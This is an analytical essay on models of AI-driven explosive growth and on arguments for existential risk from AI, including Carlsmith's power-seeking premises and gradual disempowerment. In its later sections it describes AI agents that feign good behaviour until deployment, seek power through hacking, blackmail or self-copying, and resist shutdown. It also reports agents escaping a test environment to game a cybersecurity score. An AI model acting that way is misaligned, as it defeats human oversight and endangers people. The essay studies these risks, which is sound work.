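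Acemoglu could sign the statement because it uses the words "may" and "could". It gives no growth rate or probability, and Axios attributes its wide support to its being short and vague. Some signatories make stronger claims individually. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls a drastic transformation "highly plausible" in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), and Korinek thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt. The list of signatories is good evidence that many economists take the possibility of a transformation seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think one is.

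John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that the signatories want to steer a technology before anyone knows what it will do. On a Cato Institute podcast he said that economists normally identify a market failure and show how a regulation would correct it, and that the signatories had done neither. He would deal with harms as they appear, as people did with aircraft. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, by a co-founder of Brynjolfsson's company Workhelix, welcomes the call to understand the economics but rejects the call to steer.

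Cochrane hopes that AI will be a defining technology of the age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s. But he points out that American growth has stayed between about 2 and 3.5 percent a year through every earlier invention, and that even the biggest never raised it to 10 or 15 percent. Anyone who predicts such rates has to explain why AI would break the pattern. The usual explanation is that earlier machines still needed people to work with them, whereas AI might not.

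### Labour that can be manufactured

A bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens cannot double its output by buying ten more ovens, because it also needs more bakers. A country's population grows slowly however much its businesses invest. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* identifies labour as probably the only key input that people cannot readily scale up along with the economy. If AI systems and robots could do the bakers' work, the owner could spend this year's profits on more ovens and the AI systems and robots to run them, then spend next year's larger profits on more of both.

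Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what follows for growth. In the model that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use for an economy where machines do every task, the yearly growth rate is

growth = *g* + *s* × *A* − *δ*

Here *g* is the rate of technical progress, *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that $100 of machinery makes $40 of goods a year, that owners reinvest a quarter of this, and that $5 of machinery wears out. The stock of machinery then grows by $10 − $5, or 5 percent. If better technology doubles output to $80, the stock grows by $20 − $5, or 15 percent, which is three times as fast. In an ordinary economy that growth would fade, because each additional machine would have fewer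 people to run it. In this model no input becomes scarce, so every further improvement in technology raises the growth rate.

### When research feeds on itself

The example takes technical progress as given. If AI can also do research, faster growth pays for more research, which leads to faster growth. Aghion and his co-authors describe this with an equation for the production of ideas:

*Ȧ* = *A*^φ × *F*(*BK*, *CS*)

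- *A* is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and *Ȧ* is the amount that researchers add to it in a year.
- φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is above zero if they make the next discovery easier, as the microscope did, and below zero if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.
- *K* is the stock of machines that do research, including computers, and *S* is the number of human researchers.
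- *B* and *C* are weights that depend on the share of research tasks that machines can do.
- *F* combines the two kinds of work. Aghion and his co-authors mainly treat research tasks as complements, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

When people do all the research, the equation reduces to *Ȧ* = *S* × *A*^φ. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *S* × *A*^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Progress continues at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. For decades, chip-makers have employed ever more engineers to keep up the same rate of improvement.

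When machines do all the research, *K* replaces *S*. This changes the result because better technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can build more machines. In the simplest version, *K* grows in proportion to *A*, so *Ȧ* = *A* × *A*^φ, and the growth rate is *A*^φ. Each doubling of technology then multiplies the growth rate by 2^φ, so the next doubling takes 2^(−φ) times as long. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes four years.

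| Who does the research | φ | Years for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3, 16 | 45 |
| Machines | 0.5 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | 11 |
| Machines | 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 |
| Machines | −0.5 | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3, 16 | 45 |

The feedback accelerates if φ is above zero, gives steady growth if φ is zero, and dies out if φ is below zero. In the second row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 14 years. Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a Type II result means growth would speed up until something outside the equation, such as energy or materials, stopped it. Aghion and his co-authors prove that, for φ above zero, the result still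 holds when people have to save and build the machines instead of getting them automatically.

Much depends on whether AI automates all research tasks. If some still need people and other tasks can't replace them, the number of researchers again determines how fast technology improves. A single wave of automation then makes technology better than it would have been but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, as long as φ is below 1. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year raises the long-run rate, but growth stays steady. The condition for explosive growth is much weaker if plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. Aghion and his co-authors give an example in which machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is 0.5. Growth then explodes if doubling the stock of ideas would raise output by more than about 41 percent with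 the same capital and labour.

### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would start an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The same equation describes his idea if *A* is the efficiency of AI software. When software becomes twice as efficient, an AI company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. Because the number of researchers grows in proportion to *A* without new factories, some people expect this feedback to be much faster than the feedback through the whole economy. Whether it accelerates still depends on φ and on whether AI researchers also need things that software cannot multiply, such as chips for large experiments.

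Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They say the belief that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution comes from this feedback. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the AI tools researchers already use. Some observers see the early stages of Good's explosion, and others see something like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups can point to the same productivity gains, because a gain in one year doesn't show whether the next will come sooner or later.

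Recent models of AI and economic growth produce very different results. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine two feedback loops: discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, technology reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

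Within a year, Korinek co-wrote both that paper and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which comes to nearly the opposite result for the next few years. Even in its extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. Korinek and his colleagues call this figure a likely lower bound. They assume that physical tasks, such as running experiments, hold research back, and they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. The two papers' results differ because of what each model includes. The extreme scenario's 15 percent growth comes almost entirely from AI doing existing work.

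### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask how output and wages would change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground, for example, needs far more than adding up a column of numbers. Computing improves exponentially, so machines can do steadily more demanding tasks. What happens to output and wages depends on whether there is a limit to how much computing a task can require.

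In the business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of tasks has no upper limit. Some tasks are always too complex for machines, and output grows by about 2 percent a year while wages rise indefinitely. The two AGI scenarios assume a limit, because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Machines reach that limit after 20 years in the baseline scenario and after 5 in the aggressive one. Korinek and Suh took both timelines from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so the 5-year timeline ends in 2028. Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts growth in the baseline scenario at 18 percent a year once the economy has settled down, which would double output roughly every four years.

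The 18 percent follows from the mechanism described above, in which growth depends on how much machines produce and how much of that output people reinvest once machines can do everything. Wages rise at first, because automation makes the economy more productive while people are still scarce. They collapse as machines take over more tasks and too many people compete for those that remain, until a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn. Wages can collapse even before full automation. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over much cognitive work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages first collapse, then recover as businesses build enough machines to make people scarce again.

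Korinek and Suh also show how to avoid the explosion in their model. If production needs an input that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, growth eventually stops and wages still collapse. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do all the work. The growth figures therefore hold only if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines reach it soon, and no other input runs short.

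### Epoch's GATE model

Korinek and Suh take the speed of AI progress as given. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to explain that speed in *GATE* (2025). Its model links AI development, which depends on computing power, to the automation of tasks and to an economy in which investors decide how much to spend on chips and better algorithms. This spending allows AI to do more tasks, and the additional output funds further investment.

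*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports results that surprised Epoch. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent, the paper's threshold for explosive growth, requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose one task cannot move to another. With all three in place, growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

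Some of the model's other results make these numbers hard to take literally. Its standard settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The whole AI build-out now under way comes to $2.4 trillion, according to The Korea Times. In the model, the potential gains justify the larger sum, since the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year. Investors may be far too cautious, or they may see obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho are unsure which, but they lean towards thinking that investment is too low.

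Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that their model counts a task as automated once AI is capable of doing it, whether or not any business uses AI for it. The model therefore leaves out diffusion, an important omission because diffusion is what slowed electricity's impact. It also leaves out the robots that physical work would need. However, it also omits general technical progress, which would add to growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident either way about explosive growth, and they find it especially hard to understand why some economists rule it out. Their model does make it difficult to say that such growth is impossible, but because it omits diffusion, it gives little help in predicting when that growth might occur.

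### The bottleneck objection

Farming once employed most people. Machines made it far more productive, food became cheap, and farming shrank to a small part of the economy. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that the share of spending generally shifts from industries that improve quickly to those that improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues call production of this kind a "weak link" process, because whatever is essential and hard to improve limits total output.

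An economy with two tasks shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose each meal needs one hour of cooking and one hour of serving, and people have 100 hours to work, so they make 50 meals. Now suppose AI does all the cooking. If every cook becomes a waiter, people spend all 100 hours serving and output doubles to 100 meals. It cannot rise further, however fast AI cooks. If the cooks cannot learn to wait at tables, there are still only 50 hours of serving, and output stays at 50 meals.

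Real tasks are a little more flexible. A restaurant, for example, can offer better food with less service. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks must come in fixed proportions and 1 when spending on each task stays a constant share of the total. If AI makes a share β of tasks free and people move to the rest, output can rise to at most (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)) times its original level for any σ below 1, according to the equations of Aghion and his co-authors. The table applies this limit to σ = 0 and σ = 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use. The growth rates assume that the economy reaches the limit in 15 years.

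| Share of tasks made free | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Growth per year | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5% | 1.6 times | 3.0% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 80% | 5 times | 11.3% | 25 times | 23.9% |
| 95% | 20 times | 22.1% | 400 times | 49.1% |

These are upper limits, because they assume unlimited machines, but they still allow for several years of very fast growth. At the elasticity of about 0.6 used in Epoch's model, making 30 percent of tasks free would allow output to rise to about two and a half times its starting level. An economy that did this in five years would grow by 20 percent a year, which may largely explain why 30 percent automation has such a large effect in the model. The same gain spread over 30 years would add only about 3 percentage points a year to growth, so the speed of adoption matters as much as the upper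 limit.

Bottlenecks can keep growth ordinary even in an economy that is close to full automation. In one simulation by Aghion and his co-authors, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but growth settles at about 2 percent and workers still receive around two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

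The Korea Times column that dismissed double-digit growth as an illusion uses a simple form of the argument. It puts manufacturing, law and banking at about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent. The arithmetic is fine as a rough guide, but the 20 percent figure is doubtful because AI can also do or speed up work in software, administration, accounting and much of education. The column itself cites an estimate by its author's research group at Oxford that up to 50 percent of jobs in the two countries are vulnerable to automation. The table shows how much the choice between 20 and 50 percent matters.

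### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

The most careful recent version of the objection comes from Moll and Imas, who expect rapid gains in capability but not double-digit growth. They show that an ordinary textbook model, of the kind they teach to undergraduates, produces double-digit growth once machines can replace labour. Their doubts are about whether the conditions will hold in the next 10 to 15 years, and they list five:

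- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Personal care, messy jobs that machines can only partly do, and scarce physical inputs would all get in the way.
- Someone has to buy the additional output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research and make technology itself improve explosively.

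Moll and Imas also recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has predicted growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They suspect that AI insiders give high figures partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed the work.

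Thinking in levels is a good check against careless forecasts. It is weaker as evidence, because people judge what is plausible from economies in which labour was scarce, and the dispute is about whether labour will stay scarce. Not every model needs all five conditions. In Korinek and Suh's main scenarios, AI does no research, and growth reaches 18 percent because machines can do all the other work. Only the first two conditions matter in every case, and history supports Moll and Imas on these. They stress that 4 to 5 percent is a baseline with enormous uncertainty, not a forecast, although they have bet money against 15 percent growth.

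### Robots and the remaining tasks

People who expect a transformation can accept the bottleneck argument but argue that the bottlenecks will not last. As the remaining human tasks become more expensive, whoever automates them stands to gain more. In the table above, increasing the share of automated tasks from 80 to 95 percent raises the ceiling fourfold when σ = 0 and sixteenfold when σ = 0.5. The last tasks to be automated would therefore produce the largest gains. Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

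Many of those tasks are physical, so the reply depends on robots. Korinek and Suh argue that walking and seeing feel easy to people but need a lot of computation. On that view, the advances that made chatbots possible will eventually make plumbing robots possible too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take full automation of production to mean that machines can replicate themselves. Robots would then build robots, as well as the factories, power stations and mines that more robots need. Models that cover only cognitive work omit this. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their three scenarios, which is largely why the scenarios go no further than 2030.

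The reply is weaker for services that people want from other people. A robot may be able to teach a class or comfort a patient, but parents and patients might keep paying for a person, and they could spend more on this as everything else got cheaper. Automation also can't create land or minerals, though better technology can help us use them more efficiently.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises a more technical objection, which is that a small change in one assumption can determine whether the models predict explosive growth. If doubling every input that people can accumulate gives slightly less than twice the output, growth eventually slows to a finite rate, and if it gives slightly more, output heads towards infinity. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a singularity, but it matters less for the next few decades. If a 1 percent increase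 in machines raised output by 0.95 percent, the output from each machine would halve only after the stock of machines had grown about a millionfold, and growth could be very fast until then.

The more serious problem for the reply is that building enough robots takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world had one million robots able to do most physical work, and that factories doubled the number every year. It would take ten years to reach a billion, still fewer than the number of people who work today. For most of that decade there would be too few robots to remove the bottlenecks, so double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require either capable robots almost immediately or a stock that doubled much faster than once a year.

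## The case for existential risk

Economists who model a transformation usually assume that machines do what their owners want. People who regard AI as an existential risk think this assumption may be false, or that humanity could lose control of its future even if it is true.

### From Good to "Pacing the Frontier"

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry about existential risk from AI to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines dominating humanity. Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s.

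The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned such remarks into a systematic argument, first in a 2002 paper on existential risks and later in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He relies on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, because a machine can do little to achieve any goal if people switch it off or deny it resources. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people without hating them, because they could switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

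In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, so people with different reasons for concern could all sign it.

By 2026, company heads were giving longer warnings. In January, Dario Amodei published a 19,000-word essay calling disaster plausible but not inevitable and rejecting both "doomerism" and indifference, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a day to say hello. He pointed out that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent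 line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They write that these companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people can understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools (Willison, 2026). They include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories want to be able to slow down if it becomes necessary, but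 they do not ask anyone to slow down now (Nolan, 2026).

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a longtime supporter of fast development, has said that companies may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Some critics suspect the signatories of advertising their products or of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) answers that he signed because he agrees with the letter, and that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. Sincere people can still be wrong, and neither the letter nor the 2023 statement explains why an AI system would resist control.

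### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into steps that readers can accept or reject one at a time. He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy; they make and carry out plans to pursue objectives; and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. The table lists these systems as strategic agents.

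Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six estimates gives his probability that all the premises are true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building strategic agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than agents that will, but look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
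| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear leak. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist the people cleaning it up. An AI that wanted to keep its power would do both, perhaps more cleverly than the people trying to stop it.

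### Whether anyone will build such agents

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a review of the evidence up to November 2025, challenges the early steps most directly. In the classic argument, as El Louadi describes it, an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. He finds no evidence for any of these steps. He reports that no AI system had kept improving itself without people. Attempts at this brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers had thought of every major design advance since 2023. He calls current models narrow products of statistics with no strategic awareness.

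El Louadi supports this with two graphs, but neither is good evidence. The first shows the errors of AI models falling smoothly, without the sudden acceleration an intelligence explosion would cause. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a known formula, so it would have been smooth however the models had actually performed. The second compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they had to shrink as the models approached the maximum score of 100 percent.

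His point about human researchers is much better. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic weakens it somewhat, but people there still direct the work, and nobody has yet shown an AI system improving itself indefinitely on its own.

Carlsmith can concede all this, because his argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He says he puts less weight than other writers on recursive self-improvement and on a single system dominating the world. An agent that a company built slowly, at great expense and with human ideas, would still satisfy his first premise if it had the three properties.

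Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise was that developers might not need agents, because collections of specialised programs might do the same work without any of them planning or understanding its situation. This has become harder to believe since AI companies began selling agents that carry out long tasks. But an agent that spends an afternoon repairing software needs far less understanding of power than Carlsmith's definition requires. If the first two premises were certain, his estimate would be the product of the other four figures, 9.9 percent, which is nearly twice his original result.

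### Why safe agents may be harder to build

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, not by writing aims into it, and they can't reliably tell what the resulting system is trying to do. If a developer rewards an assistant whenever users rate its answers highly, the assistant might learn to be right, or it might learn to please people. Both aims lead to much the same behaviour in training, but only an assistant that aims to please would say something false because a user badly wanted to hear it.

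An assistant that flatters people is mostly a nuisance. Carlsmith is worried about a far more capable agent with a slightly wrong long-term aim, because almost any such aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference. The agent might also pass its tests. If it could distinguish training from use and aimed to be deployed, it would have a reason to behave well until deployment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which divides Carlsmith's argument into smaller claims, includes the condition that some systems can make this distinction.

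Carlsmith still thinks this premise is more likely to be false than true. He expects that building an agent that would never seek power will be very difficult, but developers may not have to. The agent only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. Deception also requires a particular combination of motives, and testers will be looking for it.

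El Louadi thinks that the faults of current models are evidence against existential risk. In his view, models invent facts because they complete patterns too confidently, and they flatter users because they defer to people too much. Neither fault is a sign of seeking power. He adds that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude, but he cites no measurement.

Defenders of the premise can accept his account of flattery, since it is a small case of developers rewarding one thing and getting another. Better test results are also less reassuring if a system can recognise a test. El Louadi wrote before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios reported. The incident was far from lethal, but the agents were clearly pursuing a measured score by means their developers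 had not intended.

### From failures to disempowerment

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Companies have strong reasons to avoid failures on that scale, and Carlsmith expects smaller failures to provide warning first. He still puts the fourth premise at 65 percent because he has already assumed that dangerous agents are tempting to deploy. Many organisations could deploy them, and careful organisations might feel they had to follow less careful ones.

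The fifth premise is a much bigger step. Carlsmith lists ways in which an agent might gain power, including hacking, paying or blackmailing people, influencing politics, copying itself and developing weapons. Several of these take time. Some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, so an agent that wanted power would face many of the same bottlenecks as a company that wanted to grow.

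People would also react to a frightening AI failure, perhaps with recalls, new laws or an international ban. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and most societies have avoided human cloning. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could well be enough, but he describes several ways they could fail. Capabilities might advance too quickly for anyone to learn from experience. Safe systems might be more expensive or less useful than risky ones, which would put careful organisations at a disadvantage. An agent might also behave well for years after deployment and act only once other failures had weakened society.

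The audits and access limits that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would make each of these steps harder. Whether they would be enough depends largely on how much more capable the agents were than the people and software guarding them, and there is little direct evidence on that question.

Carlsmith is most confident about the last premise, that losing power permanently would be a catastrophe. He doubts the optimistic view that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and build a good future without us. A machine programmed to lose at chess would get better at losing if it were more intelligent, but it wouldn't start trying to win. He does think that sharing power with AI systems might one day be right, particularly if they are conscious, but he objects to people having no choice in the matter.

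### The trouble with multiplying

The product is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got results from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

Splitting the argument into more premises also tends to lower the result, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises at 90 percent each multiply to 53 percent, and ten multiply to 35 percent. Carlsmith checked for this by restating his argument in three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This check is weak because he had already settled on the longer version and tried to keep his numbers consistent with it.

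A subtler problem is that the premises are correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each independently have an 80 percent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who considers each premise separately will give each one 45 percent and multiply to get 9 percent, but the chance that all three are true is 26 percent. If premise 3 is true, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of premise 4 rises to 72 percent. If premise 4 is also true, the chance of premise 5 rises to 79 percent. Carlsmith asks for these adjusted probabilities, but he warns that people find it difficult to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true.

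Carlsmith's total also leaves out some routes to the same outcome, such as someone building dangerous agents out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong before there is a catastrophe, and Soares thinks it may be more natural to count the many separate ways to reach one. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that Carlsmith should ask how people might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. If safety needed five things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, people would be safe only 33 percent of the time. A cautious estimate of 80 percent per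 step can therefore produce a high or low risk, depending on whether the author lists the steps to safety or the steps to catastrophe.

Other considerations favor a lower estimate. Carlsmith notes that detailed stories about the future generally turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI with already worry about it. Guessing the total risk directly would not remove these biases, and it would hide the reasoning. His numbers are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating how large the risk is.

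### Catastrophe as the default

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like today's methods. In Carlsmith's scheme, this means treating premises 3 to 6 as nearly certain. Keeping his first two figures unchanged would then put the risk at about 52 percent, although superhuman AI is a higher bar than the AI his premises describe.

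Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part. Evolution produced people in a loosely similar way. It favoured ancestors who had more children, but it gave people desires that only roughly matched that criterion, and they went on to invent contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with preferences that fit their training just as loosely. They argue that very few of the futures such a system might prefer would include people, and that a system far more intelligent than us would bring about the future it preferred. Developers can fix a weak system after it fails, but they would not get a second attempt with one that could defeat them.

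The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but it leaves out the control that developers have over AI. As Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees, whose fate is now largely in human hands, did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas AI developers can choose the training data, examine the results and start again. That control may not be enough, but the analogy can't show that it will fail.

In his January essay, Amodei accuses pessimists of tacitly assuming that an AI system will be fixed on a single, coherent, narrow goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On The Adolescence of Technology* replies that pessimists argue for this rather than simply assuming it. The correction is fair, but the argument still has to be right about systems nobody has built. El Louadi objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat catastrophe as certain where others treat it as probable, and that their evidence consists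 of thought experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure only in systems that could defeat us, so good behaviour in weaker systems would hardly count against their view. They explain coherently how a catastrophe could happen but give much less reason to be nearly sure that it would.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares all worry about AI systems taking power from people. Kasirzadeh calls the usual version of this worry the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up similarly, through emissions that each seem minor.

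She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe, and governments watch everyone. Then criminals or states use AI to attack power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

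No single AI system in this story is especially powerful or has goals of its own. Kasirzadeh uses the story to argue against separating the social dangers of AI from the existential ones, since social dangers might add up to an existential one. The decisive risk hypothesis suggests central control over the most advanced systems, while the accumulative risk hypothesis calls for many agencies to watch different sectors and share what they find.

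One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and she points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the example supports the speed of a collapse better than its permanence. To the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, she answers that the complexity is realistic and that societies should build better ways to monitor it. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't make the scenario more probable, and the scenario requires at least as many things to go wrong together as Carlsmith's does.

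### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that needs no final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less obviously, because these institutions can't function without people. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending. A café sells people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

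If AI does people's work more cheaply, they lose some of their influence over the economy. Companies that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't. People stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes companies rely on AI even more. Unless governments redistribute the proceeds, fewer people earn enough to influence what the economy produces.

This can happen while living standards rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy grows by 15 percent a year and household spending by 3 percent. After 20 years households are 1.8 times as rich, but their share of total spending has fallen from 70 percent to about 8 percent. Most of the economy now serves other purposes, such as building computers for AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the economy grew by 5 percent a year instead, the household share would still be 48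 percent, so the outcome depends heavily on the speed of the transformation.

Absolute disempowerment is worse. AI companies and the systems they run might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities, even in a very rich economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs. Most of the precautions it suggests apply after developers release an AI system, and concern how society uses AI and provides for those who lose their income.

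Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI profits to one that lives off oil, which can ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. AI could also replace police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to write laws that few citizens could understand.

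Harmful ideologies have always been limited because a movement that destroyed its own followers could not last. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would disappear if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

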